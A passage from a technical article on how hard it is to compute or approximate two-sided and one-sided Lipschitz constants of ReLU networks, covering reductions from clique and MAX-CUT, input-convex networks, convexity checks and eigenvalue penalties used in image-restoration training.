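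Determining which patterns are reachable can be what makes L hard to compute. When the input is measured in the ℓ1 norm, L is the largest absolute value that any entry of the gradient takes. If every pattern were reachable, this would be easy to compute, because one could maximize each entry by turning on exactly the units that increase it and minimize it by turning on exactly the units that decrease it. Yet *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that computing L is NP-hard for two-layer networks in this norm too. The theorem covers every p-norm, where |x|_p = (Σ|x_i|^p)^(1/p), from p = 1 to p = ∞, as well as p between 0 and 1, where the formula no longer defines a norm.

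### What high dimension does

People often blame this kind of hardness on high dimension. The reduction from MAX-CUT fits that description, since it uses one input per edge of the graph. With few inputs, most patterns of a two-layer network are unreachable. Each hidden unit switches on or off at a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes divide d-dimensional space into at most 1 + n + … + C(n, d) regions, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d things out of n. For 100 hidden units this gives:

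| Inputs d | Largest possible number of reachable patterns |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 166,751 |
| 10 | 2×10¹³ |
| 20 | 7×10²⁰ |
| 100 | 1.3×10³⁰ |

An algorithm can list the regions, compute the gradient on each and keep the longest one. Unlike the grid search that Scaman and Virmaux use as a baseline in two dimensions, this can't miss a narrow region. It also works for deeper networks. Within a region of the first hidden layer, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of x, so each second-layer unit switches at a hyperplane and divides the region further. Froese and colleagues show that for ℓ layers (ℓ − 1 of them hidden) with at most n units each, the running time is n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in N, the number of bits needed to write down the network.

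For fixed d and ℓ this is polynomial time, but the exponent grows with d. A better algorithm would take time ρ(d) times a fixed power of N, where ρ can be any function. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable. With n = 1,000 and d = 10, for example, n^d is 10³⁰, while 2^d·n³ is only about 10¹². Some questions about ReLU networks are fixed-parameter tractable. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024), for instance, gives an algorithm that takes time (d + 1)^d times a polynomial to decide whether a single ReLU layer ever sends two different inputs to the same output.

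There is almost certainly no fixed-parameter algorithm for computing the Lipschitz constant, because the problem is W[1]-hard in d. This means that a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would give one for every problem in the class W[1]. One of those problems is finding a clique, a set of k nodes that are all joined to one another, in a graph of n nodes. Trying every set of k nodes takes about n^k steps, and nobody has found a fixed-parameter algorithm for this problem.

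The proof by Froese and colleagues starts from the problem of finding a clique with one node of each colour in a graph whose nodes have k colours. Each node gets a whole-number label, chosen so that no two pairs of labels have the same sum. (The labels 1, 2, 4, 8 work, but 1, 2, 3, 4 don't, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3.) The network has one input per colour. For each colour, some hidden units compute a function of that colour's input that is zero except for a narrow spike of height 1 at each of the colour's labels. For each pair of colours, other units compute a function of the sum of the two inputs, with a spike at the sum of the two endpoint labels of each edge between those colours.

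There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 of these functions. All of them can be positive at once only if the inputs select a clique, because each colour's function picks out a node and each pair's function tests for an edge. One more input, y, shifts all the other inputs together by T·y. If the graph has a clique, all T functions rise together at some point, and the slope there in the y direction is 8T². Otherwise, at every point at least one function is flat, and L is at most 8T² − 8. For three colours, T = 6, so L is at least 288 if there is a clique and at most 280 if there isn't. The construction uses a single hidden layer.

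The reduction needs only k + 1 inputs for a clique of size k, so a lower bound on the time to find cliques becomes a lower bound in terms of d. Such a bound follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the problem 3-SAT. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition has the form "A or B or C" and A, B and C are variables or their negations. The hypothesis is that no algorithm solves this in time 2^(o(n)), where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm that takes time 2^(√n).

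Under this hypothesis, no algorithm computes L for two-layer networks in time ρ(d)·N^(o(d)), for any function ρ. So the d in the exponent can't be reduced to √d, for example, even if the running time is allowed an enormous extra factor that depends only on d. Listing the regions is therefore close to optimal in the worst case.

### What depth does

A second hidden layer makes the constant hard to approximate even roughly. Jordan and Dimakis prove this by a reduction from the maximum independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined by an edge. Their network has one input per point of the graph. An input near 1 means the point is in the set, and an input near −1 means it is not.

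The first hidden layer limits each input to the range from −1 to 1. The second has one unit per point. A unit turns on only if its point's value is close to 1 and the values of all that point's neighbours are close to −1. The units of two neighbouring points can't both be on, so the points whose units are on form an independent set. Each unit's output weight is 1/(g + 1), where g is the number of neighbours its point has.

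With this weight, each unit that is on can add exactly 1 to the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Contributions from different units never cancel, because every point in the set contributes a positive entry and every neighbour a negative one. The largest possible sum is therefore the size of the maximum independent set. This largest sum is also the Lipschitz constant for inputs measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and a variant with one extra input covers the ℓ1 norm.

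Maximum independent set is one of the hardest problems to approximate, so under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate of L within a factor of d^(1−c) for any constant c > 0. With d = 10,000 and c = 0.1, that factor is about 4,000. Here d must be the number of inputs. Jordan and Dimakis also describe it as the size of the network's encoding, but their reduction doesn't support this. A graph with d points can have about d²/2 edges, each of which needs its own weights, so the factor is only about the square root of the encoding size.

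Later work made this distinction unimportant by showing that, for three-layer networks, approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues prove this by adding one ReLU to the end of a two-layer network. They sum the T spike functions from the clique construction, without the extra input y, then subtract T − 1 and apply the ReLU. The sum reaches T if there is a clique and never exceeds T − 1 otherwise. Without a clique, the output is zero everywhere, so L = 0. With a clique, the output is 1 at some point and falls to 0 when one input moves by 1/8, so L is at least 8. An estimate of L within any constant factor, or with an absolute error below 4, would distinguish the two cases.

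A steep slope can't go undetected in this way in a two-layer network, because each hidden unit i produces a fold along its entire hyperplane, where the gradient jumps by u_iw_i. The gradient on one side of the fold must be at least half as long as the jump, so every jump has length at most 2L. Once units that share a hyperplane are merged, the lengths of all the jumps plus the length of the gradient at any one point add up to at least L and at most (2n + 1)L. This crude estimate takes polynomial time, and its error factor grows only linearly with n. In the three-layer network above, by contrast, the only folds may be around one tiny bump somewhere in the input space.

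With enough layers, L is hard to compute even for a network with a single input. Li and colleagues prove this with the tent function

g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying g n times gives a zigzag with 2ⁿ linear pieces, although the network has only two units per layer. With 50 such layers, the interval has about 10¹⁵ pieces.

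They use these pieces to encode MAX-2SAT. The input to this problem is a list of conditions of the form "A or B" on n true-or-false variables, and the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Each of the 2ⁿ small intervals stands for one assignment of the variables. For each variable, part of the network computes a signal that has a spike on the intervals where the variable is true and is zero on the others. All the spikes have the same shape, with slopes of ±2^(n+1). Taking the maximum of two signals gives "or", and adding up the results counts the satisfied conditions. On each interval the output is therefore a spike multiplied by the number of conditions that the assignment satisfies, so

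L = 2^(n+1) × (the largest number of conditions that can hold together).

The constant is astronomically large, but the network has only polynomially many units, and its weights are small whole numbers.

Because MAX-2SAT is hard to approximate, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees an approximation factor below 22/21 for single-input networks, unless P = NP. Froese and colleagues prove the stronger result that achieving any factor is NP-hard. In their construction, the first layers split the single input into k digits and pass each digit on as if it were a separate input. So having few inputs makes L tractable only if there are also few layers.

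### Input-convex networks

Some restrictions on the weights make the problem easier. A network is input-convex if no weight matrix after the first has negative entries, which makits output a convex function of the input. It is useful to build convexity in this way because recognising whether a network computes a convex function is hard for three or more layers. Froese and colleagues prove that, for input-convex networks of any depth with one output, L can be computed in polynomial time in the ℓ1 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the running time is 2^d times a polynomial, so the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d.

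This is because one can ignore the biases of such a network without changing L, and the gradients of the network without biases form a polytope, a set defined by linear constraints. Linear programming can maximise a linear function over this set in polynomial time. In the ℓ1 norm, L is the largest absolute entry of any gradient, so one can find it by maximising and minimising each of the d entries, which takes 2d linear programs. In the ℓ∞ norm, L is the largest sum of the absolute values of a gradient's entries, and finding it takes one linear program for each of the 2^d ways to choose their signs.

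The Euclidean norm has no such short list of linear functions, and computing the Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for input-convex networks. The MAX-CUT network is input-convex because all its output weights are positive. Froese and colleagues report that several groups independently proved in 2026 that the Euclidean problem is also W[1]-hard in d for two-layer networks of this kind.

Approximation is easier in this case. Froese and colleagues give a randomised method for two-layer input-convex networks that replaces the hidden layer with a smaller one of about d·log(d)/ε² units, where d is the number of inputs. With high probability, this changes L by a factor of at most 1 + ε. Listing the regions of the smaller network then gives a good estimate of L in time exponential in d but polynomial in the original number of units. This makes it practical to estimate L for a wide network of this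 kind if it has few inputs, even in the Euclidean norm.

### What this leaves open about trained networks

The proofs of these theorems use networks designed to be difficult. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network with spikes at carefully chosen whole numbers, or with a slope of 2⁵⁰ on intervals of length 2⁻⁵⁰. The theorems are worst-case results, so they don't establish that L is hard to compute for any particular trained network, or that existing upper bounds are loose.

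Jordan and Dimakis point out that the solvers behind their exact algorithm usually need much less time than the worst case, although they don't expect the algorithm to scale to the largest image classifiers. The constant is also easier to compute over a small region around one input than over the whole space, because many hidden units stay on or stay off throughout the region, and only the units that can switch add to the number of patterns to check.

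On the other hand, small changes to the weights would not remove all the hard cases. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes a result by Soltanalian on exact verification, the problem of proving that a ReLU network's outputs stay within stated limits. Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight and bias of an arbitrary network before verification. Even then, no verifier that is always correct runs in polynomial time on average, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. The result concerns verification rather than Lipschitz constants, and a network with added noise is not the same as a trained one. Whether training tends to produce networks whose constants are easy to compute is still an open question.

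Jordan and Dimakis note that deciding whether L is at most a given number is coNP-complete, meaning that it is coNP-hard and also belongs to coNP. If every correct upper bound had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. So some networks probably have no short proof of their exact constant, and even unlimited computing time would not produce one.

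## Is the one-sided constant any easier to compute?

The one-sided constant is no easier to compute in the worst case. Computing osL is NP-hard for two-layer networks, and so is deciding whether it is positive or negative, which a proof of contraction depends on. There appears to be no published theorem on either problem, but both results follow in a few lines from the published theorems on L.

### A single input

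The one-sided constant is easy to compute at a single input. The activation pattern there determines the Jacobian J, and the constant is the largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2. For a field in d dimensions, a standard routine finds this eigenvalue in roughly d³ operations, which takes a laptop about a second when d = 1,000. Deciding only whether a symmetric matrix has a positive eigenvalue is even simpler. Ahmadi and Hall (2018) note in *On the Complexity of Detecting Convexity over a Box* that Gaussian elimination along the diagonal can answer such questions in polynomial time.

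So one region with a positive eigenvalue is a short proof that osL > 0. The hard part is searching through all the regions.

Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) face this search in *Contractivity of neural ODEs* for fields of the form σ(Ax + b), where σ applies an activation to each coordinate. The Jacobian is DA, where D is a diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes. They bound osL by the largest logarithmic norm of DA over all D whose entries lie in the activation's range of slopes. They call this maximisation non-trivial and approach it by following the gradient, which can stop at a local maximum and return a value that is too low.

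### From L to osL

Let f be any network with d inputs and m outputs. Add m new inputs y, which f ignores, and define a vector field in d + m dimensions by

F(x, y) = (0, f(x)).

If J is the Jacobian of f, the symmetric part of the Jacobian of F is

½ [[0, Jᵀ], [J, 0]].

For a unit vector (a, b), the quadratic form of this matrix is b·Ja, which is at most ‖J‖|a||b|. Since |a|² + |b|² = 1, the product |a||b| is at most 1/2. Both bounds are exact when a points in the direction that J stretches most, b points along Ja, and a and b have equal length. The largest eigenvalue is therefore ‖J‖/2, and

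osL(F) = L(f)/2.

F has the same hidden units and number of layers as f, so a polynomial-time algorithm for osL would also compute L, which Scaman and Virmaux proved is NP-hard to compute for two layers. The construction also works in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, where osL(F) equals L(f) without the factor of 1/2, and L is NP-hard to compute there too.

### Deciding the sign

Now subtract a multiple of the identity. For c > 0, let

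G(x, y) = (−cx, f(x) − cy).

The extra terms are differences of ReLUs, so G still has only two layers if f does. The damping lowers the one-sided constant by c, which gives

osL(G) = L(f)/2 − c.

So osL(G) ≤ 0 exactly when L(f) ≤ 2c, and an algorithm that decides the sign of osL can also decide whether L is at most a given threshold. Together with the short proofs above, this makes deciding whether osL ≤ 0 coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

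Deciding the sign of osL can be hard even when osL is not close to zero. For three colours, the two-layer clique network of Froese and colleagues has L ≥ 288 if there is a clique and L ≤ 280 if there isn't. With c = 142, osL(G) is at least 2 in the first case and at most −2 in the second. Three colours are easy to check by brute force, but the problem becomes hard as the number of colours k grows, and the gap stays the same. Deciding whether a field contracts (osL < 0) is therefore just as hard as deciding whether osL ≤ 0.

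The same construction extends the results about dimension to osL. The clique network has k + 1 inputs and one output, so G is a field in only k + 2 dimensions. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm decides the sign of osL in time ρ(d)·N^(o(d)), so listing the regions and computing one eigenvalue on each is again close to optimal.

### Why approximation fails

L is never negative, so an estimate within a factor of 2 is meaningful, and for some networks a polynomial-time algorithm can do much better. But osL can be positive or negative, and an estimate within any positive factor of the true value must have the same sign, which is enough to solve the coNP-complete problem above. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates osL within any factor, even for two-layer networks.

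A fixed absolute error is no easier to achieve. In the clique example, an estimate with an error below 2 would be enough to determine the sign of osL. Multiplying the output weights of G by 1,000 multiplies osL by 1,000, so an error below 2,000 would then be enough.

The three-unit network from the previous section shows how a good bound on L can give a useless bound on osL. Its two-sided constant is √3 ≈ 1.73. With c = 1, the field G has osL = √3/2 − 1 ≈ −0.13, so it contracts. The product bound of 3.12 on L gives only osL ≤ 0.56. The semidefinite bound of Wang and colleagues is at most 1.25 times the true value of L for this network, but a bound that loose would give osL ≤ 0.09, which still doesn't prove contraction.

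If f has one output and positive output weights, G contracts when c > 0.5·L(f), and the semidefinite bound is guaranteed to prove it when c > 0.63·L(f). The bound can therefore fail to prove that a contracting G contracts only when c is between these two values.

A third layer removes that margin. The three-layer clique network h from the previous section is zero everywhere if there is no clique, and otherwise its slope along the first input is at least 8 somewhere. The field −x + K·h(x)e₁, where e₁ is the unit vector along that input, therefore has a one-sided constant of −1 if there is no clique and at least 8K − 1 if there is one. With K = 1,000, it is still NP-hard to tell whether the constant is −1 or at least 7,999.

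### Changing the norm or the region

The field G does not show that the problem stays hard when the algorithm can choose the norm. Its x coordinates decay on their own and drive y, but y does not affect x. Measuring y in much larger units shrinks f relative to the other terms, and G contracts in the resulting weighted norm for every c > 0. All trajectories of G therefore approach one another exponentially, even when its Euclidean osL is positive.

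It doesn't, and the clique network shows why. Call this network f again, and let e be the unit vector along its special input y, the one that shifts all the others together. Take the field

H(z) = −284z + f(z)e.

If the three-colour graph has no clique, L(f) ≤ 280, so the second term has a one-sided constant of at most 280 and osL(H) ≤ −4. If it has a clique, f has a slope of at least 288 in the direction e at some point. At that point, e is an eigenvector of the Jacobian of H with an eigenvalue of at least 4. Solutions of the linearised equation that start along e then grow at least as fast as exp(4t) in any norm, so the one-sided constant is at least 4 in every norm. Deciding whether a two-layer field contracts in at least one norm is therefore also NP-hard.

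Computing the osL over only a small region isn't always easier either. The network that encodes MAX-CUT has no biases, so scaling an input by a positive number leaves its activation pattern unchanged. Every activation pattern therefore occurs in any ball around the origin, however small, so the local osL on that ball equals the global one.

Even checking that trajectories stay in the region can be hard. Ahmadi, Majumdar and Tedrake show in *Complexity of Ten Decision Problems in Continuous Time Dynamical Systems* (2012) that, for polynomial vector fields of low degree, typically three, no polynomial-time algorithm decides whether trajectories that start in a given ball stay in it, unless P = NP.

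### Is osL harder than L?

The sign problem might suggest that osL is the harder of the two constants. With exact values, however, one can also go from L back to osL. Let L_h be the two-sided constant of the map x + h·f(x) for a small step h > 0. Expanding the squared distance, as for an Euler step, gives

osL(f) ≤ (L_h² − 1)/(2h) ≤ osL(f) + h·L(f)²/2.

An algorithm that computed two-sided constants exactly would therefore give osL to any desired accuracy. For the rotating matrix [[−1, 100], [−100, −1]], a step of h = 10⁻⁶ gives an estimate of −0.995, close to the true value of −1.

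The method fails with approximate values, because L_h is very close to 1 and the formula divides the difference between them by a tiny number. If the bound on L_h is 1% too high, the estimate of osL for the same matrix is about 10,000 instead of −1.

### Deciding whether a function is convex

Deciding whether a differentiable function is convex is a special case of deciding whether a one-sided Lipschitz constant is at most 0. A differentiable function φ is convex exactly when (∇φ(x) − ∇φ(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y, which means osL(−∇φ) ≤ 0. Two points that both follow the negative gradient of a convex function therefore never get farther apart.

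This gives hardness results for smooth fields. *NP-hardness of Deciding Convexity of Quartic Polynomials and Related Problems* (2010) proves that deciding convexity is NP-hard for polynomials of degree four. Their gradients are cubic vector fields, so deciding the sign of osL is NP-hard for such fields. Ahmadi and Hall show that deciding convexity over a box is already NP-hard for cubic polynomials. The second derivatives of a cubic polynomial are affine functions of x, so checking the Hessian at the corners of the box is enough, but a box in d dimensions has 2^d corners.

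If φ is a ReLU network, its gradient is constant on each region and jumps at the borders, so −∇φ has no finite two-sided constant, and its one-sided constant is either 0 or infinite. For φ(x) = |x|, −∇φ is −1 to the right of zero and +1 to the left, so points on opposite sides move towards each other and osL(−∇φ) = 0. For φ(x) = −|x|, the velocities are reversed. Points at t/2 and −t/2 are a distance t apart and separate at speed 2, so the definition requires ν ≥ 2/t for every t > 0, which no finite ν satisfies.

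Checking convexity therefore means checking the direction of each jump. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) proves that φ is convex if the inequality (∇φ(x) − ∇φ(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 holds for just one pair of points across each border between neighbouring regions.

Checking whether a two-layer φ is convex takes polynomial time, as Froese and colleagues explain. Each hidden unit switches at a hyperplane, and crossing it changes the slope by the same amount at every point. It is therefore enough to group the units that share a hyperplane and check that their combined change in slope is not negative. For example, −ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(−x) has a negative output weight but is convex, because its slope rises from −2 to −1 at zero.

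With three layers, deciding convexity becomes W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, Froese and colleagues conclude. The network h above is zero, and therefore convex, if there is no clique. Otherwise it takes values between 0 and 1 and is not constant. It then can't be convex on the whole space, because a convex function that rises along a line must keep rising at least as fast.

So convexity is easy to check for a two-layer φ, although the sign of osL is hard to determine for a two-layer vector field. Convexity depends on each hyperplane separately, whereas the Jacobian of a vector field sums the contributions of all active units.

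The signs of the weights aren't enough to tell whether a deeper network is convex. Gagneux and colleagues give an example of a network that computes a convex function even though one weight between its hidden layers is −1. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each. The negative weight creates a concave kink, but another unit always adds a larger convex kink in the same place. No input-convex network with the same layer sizes computes this function.

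### Boxes of matrices

We can avoid listing the regions by bounding each entry of the Jacobian above and below over the region of interest. These bounds define a box of matrices. If the symmetric part of every matrix in the box has no positive eigenvalue, then osL ≤ 0. The box usually contains many matrices that are not Jacobians of the network at any input, so the test is stricter than necessary.

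Even this simplified test is NP-hard to carry out exactly. In *Several NP-hard problems arising in robust stability analysis*, Nemirovskii (1993) proved that it is NP-hard to check whether all symmetric matrices in a box are positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalue). Reversing the signs turns this into the condition for osL ≤ 0. He also proved that the two-sided version of the test, checking whether every matrix in a box has norm at most 1, is NP-hard.

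Nemirovskii's first proof left open whether the difficulty comes only from very large numbers in the matrices. Ahmadi and Hall rule this out with a reduction from MAX-CUT. For a graph with n nodes, they consider the matrices

[[C, x], [xᵀ, s]],

where C is a fixed n×n matrix, s is a fixed number and each entry of the vector x ranges from −1 to 1. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when xᵀC⁻¹x ≤ s. The left-hand side is convex in x, so its maximum is at a corner of the cube, where every entry of x is 1 or −1. Each corner divides the nodes into two groups.

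Ahmadi and Hall choose C so that C⁻¹ is close to ((n + 1)³I − A)/4, where A_ij is 1 if an edge joins nodes i and j and 0 otherwise. At a corner, xᵀC⁻¹x is then a constant plus the number of edges between the two groups, with an error of at most 1/4. Since the number of edges is a whole number, this error is small enough that, for a suitable s, all the matrices are positive semidefinite exactly when no cut has k or more edges.

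Only the last row and column vary in this construction, so the problem can be hard even when few entries are uncertain. *Interval Linear Algebra and Computational Complexity* (2016) lists a similar result for matrices that need not be symmetric. Deciding whether every matrix in a box has only eigenvalues with negative real part is coNP-hard, even if only the last row and column vary.

The choice of norm affects how hard it is to find the worst matrix in a box, although it doesn't affect how hard it is to compute a network's exact constant. In the ℓ1 norm, the worst matrix is easy to find because the logarithmic norm is the largest column sum, and each entry in a column can be maximised separately. For the Euclidean norm, there are polynomial-time tests that are sufficient but not necessary for osL ≤ 0.

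### Monotonicity and stability

Wurm reports that deciding monotonicity is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, but there "monotone" means that raising an input never lowers the output. A vector field f is monotone in a different sense, that osL(−f) ≤ 0, and neither property implies the other. The map (x, y) → (y, x) never lowers an output when an input rises, but it takes the difference (1, −1) to (−1, 1), and their dot product is −2, so it is not monotone as a vector field. A 90-degree rotation is monotone as a vector field because the dot product is always zero, but raising one of its inputs lowers an output.

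Someone who only needs trajectories to converge to one equilibrium can try to prove that instead of contraction, usually with a Lyapunov function. Such a function is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and decreasing along trajectories. A neural network can serve as the Lyapunov function, but *Hyperlyve* (2026) proves that even checking whether a ReLU network is positive everywhere in a region except at the equilibrium is coNP-complete.

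Stability can be even harder to decide than contraction. *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* (2021) proves that the global stability of a linear system controlled by a ReLU network is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every such system. The sign of osL, however, is decidable, because a ReLU network has finitely many regions and an algorithm can check them all.

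## Which ways of estimating the two-sided constant fail for the one-sided one?

The usual layer-by-layer method of bounding the two-sided constant L fails for the one-sided constant osL. Estimating the constants from Jacobians at sampled inputs works for both, but osL needs a different eigenvalue algorithm, and no finite sample gives an upper bound on either constant. Unlike L, osL has an exact rule for damping terms, and a change of norm can make osL negative.

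### Composition

The product bound comes from the composition rule for two-sided constants:

L(f∘g) ≤ L(f)·L(g).

osL has no such rule. Let R rotate the plane by 90 degrees. Since Rv is always perpendicular to v, the field sRx has osL = 0 for every s > 0. The field sR⁻¹x turns the other way and also has osL = 0. But applying one after the other gives s²x, whose one-sided constant is s². With s = 100, two fields with a constant of 0 compose to a field with a constant of 10,000. As s can be anything, no formula that uses only osL(f) and osL(g) can bound osL(f∘g). Negative constants don't help either, because −x has osL = −1 and applying it twice gives x, with osL = 1.

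A more basic obstacle is that layers usually change the dimension. The one-sided constant is defined only when the input and output have the same dimension, so a map from 10 inputs to 500 hidden units has none.

Some special compositions do behave well. For any matrix B,

(Bᵀg(Bx) − Bᵀg(By))·(x − y) = (g(Bx) − g(By))·(Bx − By),

so if osL(g) ≤ 0, the field Bᵀg(Bx) also has a one-sided constant of at most 0. This requires the outer matrix to be the transpose of the inner one, which ordinary training does not produce.

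*Learning pseudo-contractive denoisers for inverse problems* (Wei, Chen and Li, 2024) proves another rule, for a map D followed or preceded by other processing steps. For k and θ between 0 and 1, suppose that kx + (1 − k)D(x) has a two-sided constant of at most 1, and that P(x) = θN(x) + (1 − θ)x with L(N) ≤ 1. If k ≤ 1 − θ, then osL(D∘P) ≤ 1. Both assumptions bound two-sided constants, so knowing the one-sided constants of the parts is still not enough to apply the rule.

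### Sums and shifts

For a sum of two fields, the dot product in the definition of osL splits into two terms, so

osL(f + g) ≤ osL(f) + osL(g).

Aminzare and Sontag prove this for any norm, and also that osL(af) = a·osL(f) for a ≥ 0. L obeys the same two rules. The constants differ when we subtract a multiple of the identity. This changes the dot product by exactly −c|x − y|² for every pair of points, so

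osL(f − c·identity) = osL(f) − c.

For L, the triangle inequality only places the new constant somewhere between |L(f) − c| and L(f) + c.

The shift rule is useful for leaky dynamics, x′ = −cx + g(x), where the state decays at rate c unless g drives it. Since osL(g) ≤ L(g), the field's one-sided constant is at most −c + L(g). The product bound on g alone therefore proves contraction if it is below c, which the product bound on the whole field can never do.

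The bound can be very loose, though. Take the leaky network

x′ = −x + ReLU(Wx), W = [[−10, 10], [10, −10]].

Since ‖W‖ = 20, osL ≤ 19. Using the exact two-sided constant of ReLU(Wx), 10√2 ≈ 14.1, lowers this bound only to 13.1. Exactly one unit is on wherever x₁ ≠ x₂, so the Jacobian is either [[−11, 10], [0, −1]] or [[−1, 0], [10, −11]]. In both cases the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is −6 + √50, so osL ≈ 1.07. Most of the error comes from the −10 entries on the diagonal of W, which pull trajectories together but count towards L(g) as if they pushed them apart.

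Many image denoisers are residual networks of the form D(x) = x − N(x), where N estimates the noise. By the shift rule, osL(D) = 1 + osL(−N), so osL(D) ≤ 1 exactly when N is monotone. Wei and colleagues call such a denoiser pseudo-contractive. They use it to restore blurred images by looking for a fixed point of D − ∇G, where G is a convex function that measures the mismatch with the blurred image. Because G is convex, osL(−∇G) ≤ 0, so the sum rule gives osL(D − ∇G) ≤ 1 however large ∇G is. The two-sided constant of the same map could be as large as L(D) + L(∇G).

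### The largest eigenvalue at one input

At a single input, osL is the largest eigenvalue of S = (J + Jᵀ)/2. A greyscale image of 256×256 pixels has 65,536 coordinates, so the Jacobian of a network that maps such images to images of the same size has 4.3 billion entries. A standard eigenvalue routine that takes a second on a matrix for 1,000 coordinates would take about three days on this one.

Automatic differentiation, the technique that computes gradients in training, can compute Jv and Jᵀv for any vector v without storing J, with about as much computation as a few evaluations of the network. Half their sum is Sv.

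Power iteration can find ‖J‖. It starts from a random v and repeatedly replaces it with JᵀJv, rescaled to length 1. Each step multiplies the part of v along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the part with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate. JᵀJ has no negative eigenvalues, and its largest is ‖J‖². Multiplying by J alone is not enough, because a matrix such as [[0, 100], [0, 0]] has norm 100 even though both of its eigenvalues are 0.

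Power iteration on S finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, which may not be the largest eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues of S are 3 and −5, it returns −5 and misses the 3, even though the 3 disproves contraction in the plain norm. For the field (0, f(x)) from the previous section, the nonzero eigenvalues of S come in pairs of equal size and opposite sign, so the iteration may never converge.

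Adding a multiple of the identity fixes this problem. If no eigenvalue of S exceeds ρ in absolute value, S + ρI has no negative eigenvalues, and power iteration on it finds λmax(S) + ρ. In *Learning Truly Monotone Operators with Applications to Nonlinear Inverse Problems*, Belkouchi, Pesquet and colleagues (2024) find the smallest eigenvalue similarly. They estimate ρ with one power iteration and then run another on ρI − S.

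The shift makes the iteration slower. Suppose S has one eigenvalue at −1 and the rest spread between −2 and −100. Adding 100 makes the top two 99 and 98, so each step shrinks the unwanted part by only 1%, and reducing it a hundredfold takes about 450 steps. The Lanczos method needs roughly 30 steps. It keeps all the vectors v, Sv, S²v and so on, and finds the largest eigenvalue of S within the space they span. Adding a multiple of the identity to S doesn't change this space, so the method needs no shift.

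Stopping any of these methods early underestimates the largest eigenvalue of S or overestimates the smallest, because v·Sv lies between the two for every unit vector v. An unfinished run therefore makes a field look more contracting, or more monotone, than it is.

### Training with a penalty

Several groups have used these algorithms during training, adding a penalty to the loss whenever the constant at some input is too large. They do this because many image-restoration algorithms apply a network repeatedly and are guaranteed to converge only if the network satisfies a Lipschitz or monotonicity condition.

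Pesquet, Repetti and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Maximally Monotone Operators for Image Recovery*, use a two-sided constant to obtain a monotone operator. They train a denoiser D so that Q = 2D − identity has L(Q) ≤ 1. A classical theorem then implies that D = (identity + A)⁻¹ for some monotone A, which may take several values at one point. They add a training penalty on ‖J_Q‖², which power iteration can estimate without a shift, and apply the penalty at a random point on the line between each clean image and the network's output. On 68 noisy test images, the largest ‖J_Q‖² was 31.36 without the penalty, 1.03 with a penalty weight of 5×10⁻⁶ and 0.98 with a weight of 10⁻⁵. In deblurring tests on ten images, the algorithm's steps shrank steadily in every run with a weight of 10⁻⁵ or more, but only in most runs with a weight of 5×10⁻⁶.

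Belkouchi and colleagues directly penalise the smallest eigenvalue of the symmetric part S. Their network F imitates a camera that blurs an image and saturates its bright areas, and they want F to be monotone, meaning that osL(−F) ≤ 0. They compute the penalty at one point per batch of training images, a random mixture of a sharp image and its degraded version. Differentiating through the whole power iteration would take a lot of computation, so they treat the final eigenvector v as fixed and differentiate only v·Sv. This gives the right gradient if v has converged and its eigenvalue is not repeated. Guglielmi and colleagues use the same eigenvalue derivative in their search over activation slopes.

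They tested eight combinations of blur, saturation and training noise on 256×256 crops of 68 test images, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

| | With the penalty | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest eigenvalue found on the test images | 0.0066 to 0.0191 | −0.30 to −0.17 |
| Mean absolute error per pixel | 0.0053 to 0.0157 | 0.0014 to 0.0030 |

The penalty made the smallest eigenvalue positive on all the test images, but it made the error 1.9 to 5.4 times larger. Some of that increase is unavoidable when the camera model is not monotone. The convergence theorem for the restoration algorithm requires F to be monotone at every allowed image, and tests on 68 images cannot establish that.

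A one-sided condition can reduce accuracy much less than a two-sided one. Wei and colleagues trained the same denoising network with no constraint, with a penalty meant to enforce osL ≤ 1, and with a penalty meant to enforce L ≤ 1. For noise with a standard deviation of 15, the average peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) was 33.08 decibels with no constraint, 33.01 with the one-sided penalty and 31.68 with the two-sided penalty. The one-sided penalty therefore raised the squared error by less than 2%, and the two-sided one by about 38%. As printed, their algorithm for the two-sided penalty multiplies by J alone, so it may have enforced a weaker condition than L ≤ 1. If so, enforcing L ≤ 1 itself could reduce accuracy even more.

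Their one-sided penalty is also flawed, because it decreases as eigenvalues grow beyond 2. It uses the fact that an eigenvalue λ is at most 1 exactly when |λ/(λ − 2)| ≤ 1, rather than shifting S, but this expression falls from 3 at λ = 3 to 1.25 at λ = 10. The outcome also depends on the penalty weight. On a set of twelve test images, the largest norm they measured for their penalised networks was 0.9987 with a weight of 10⁻³, but 1.46 with a weight of 10⁻⁴.

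### Searching for the worst input

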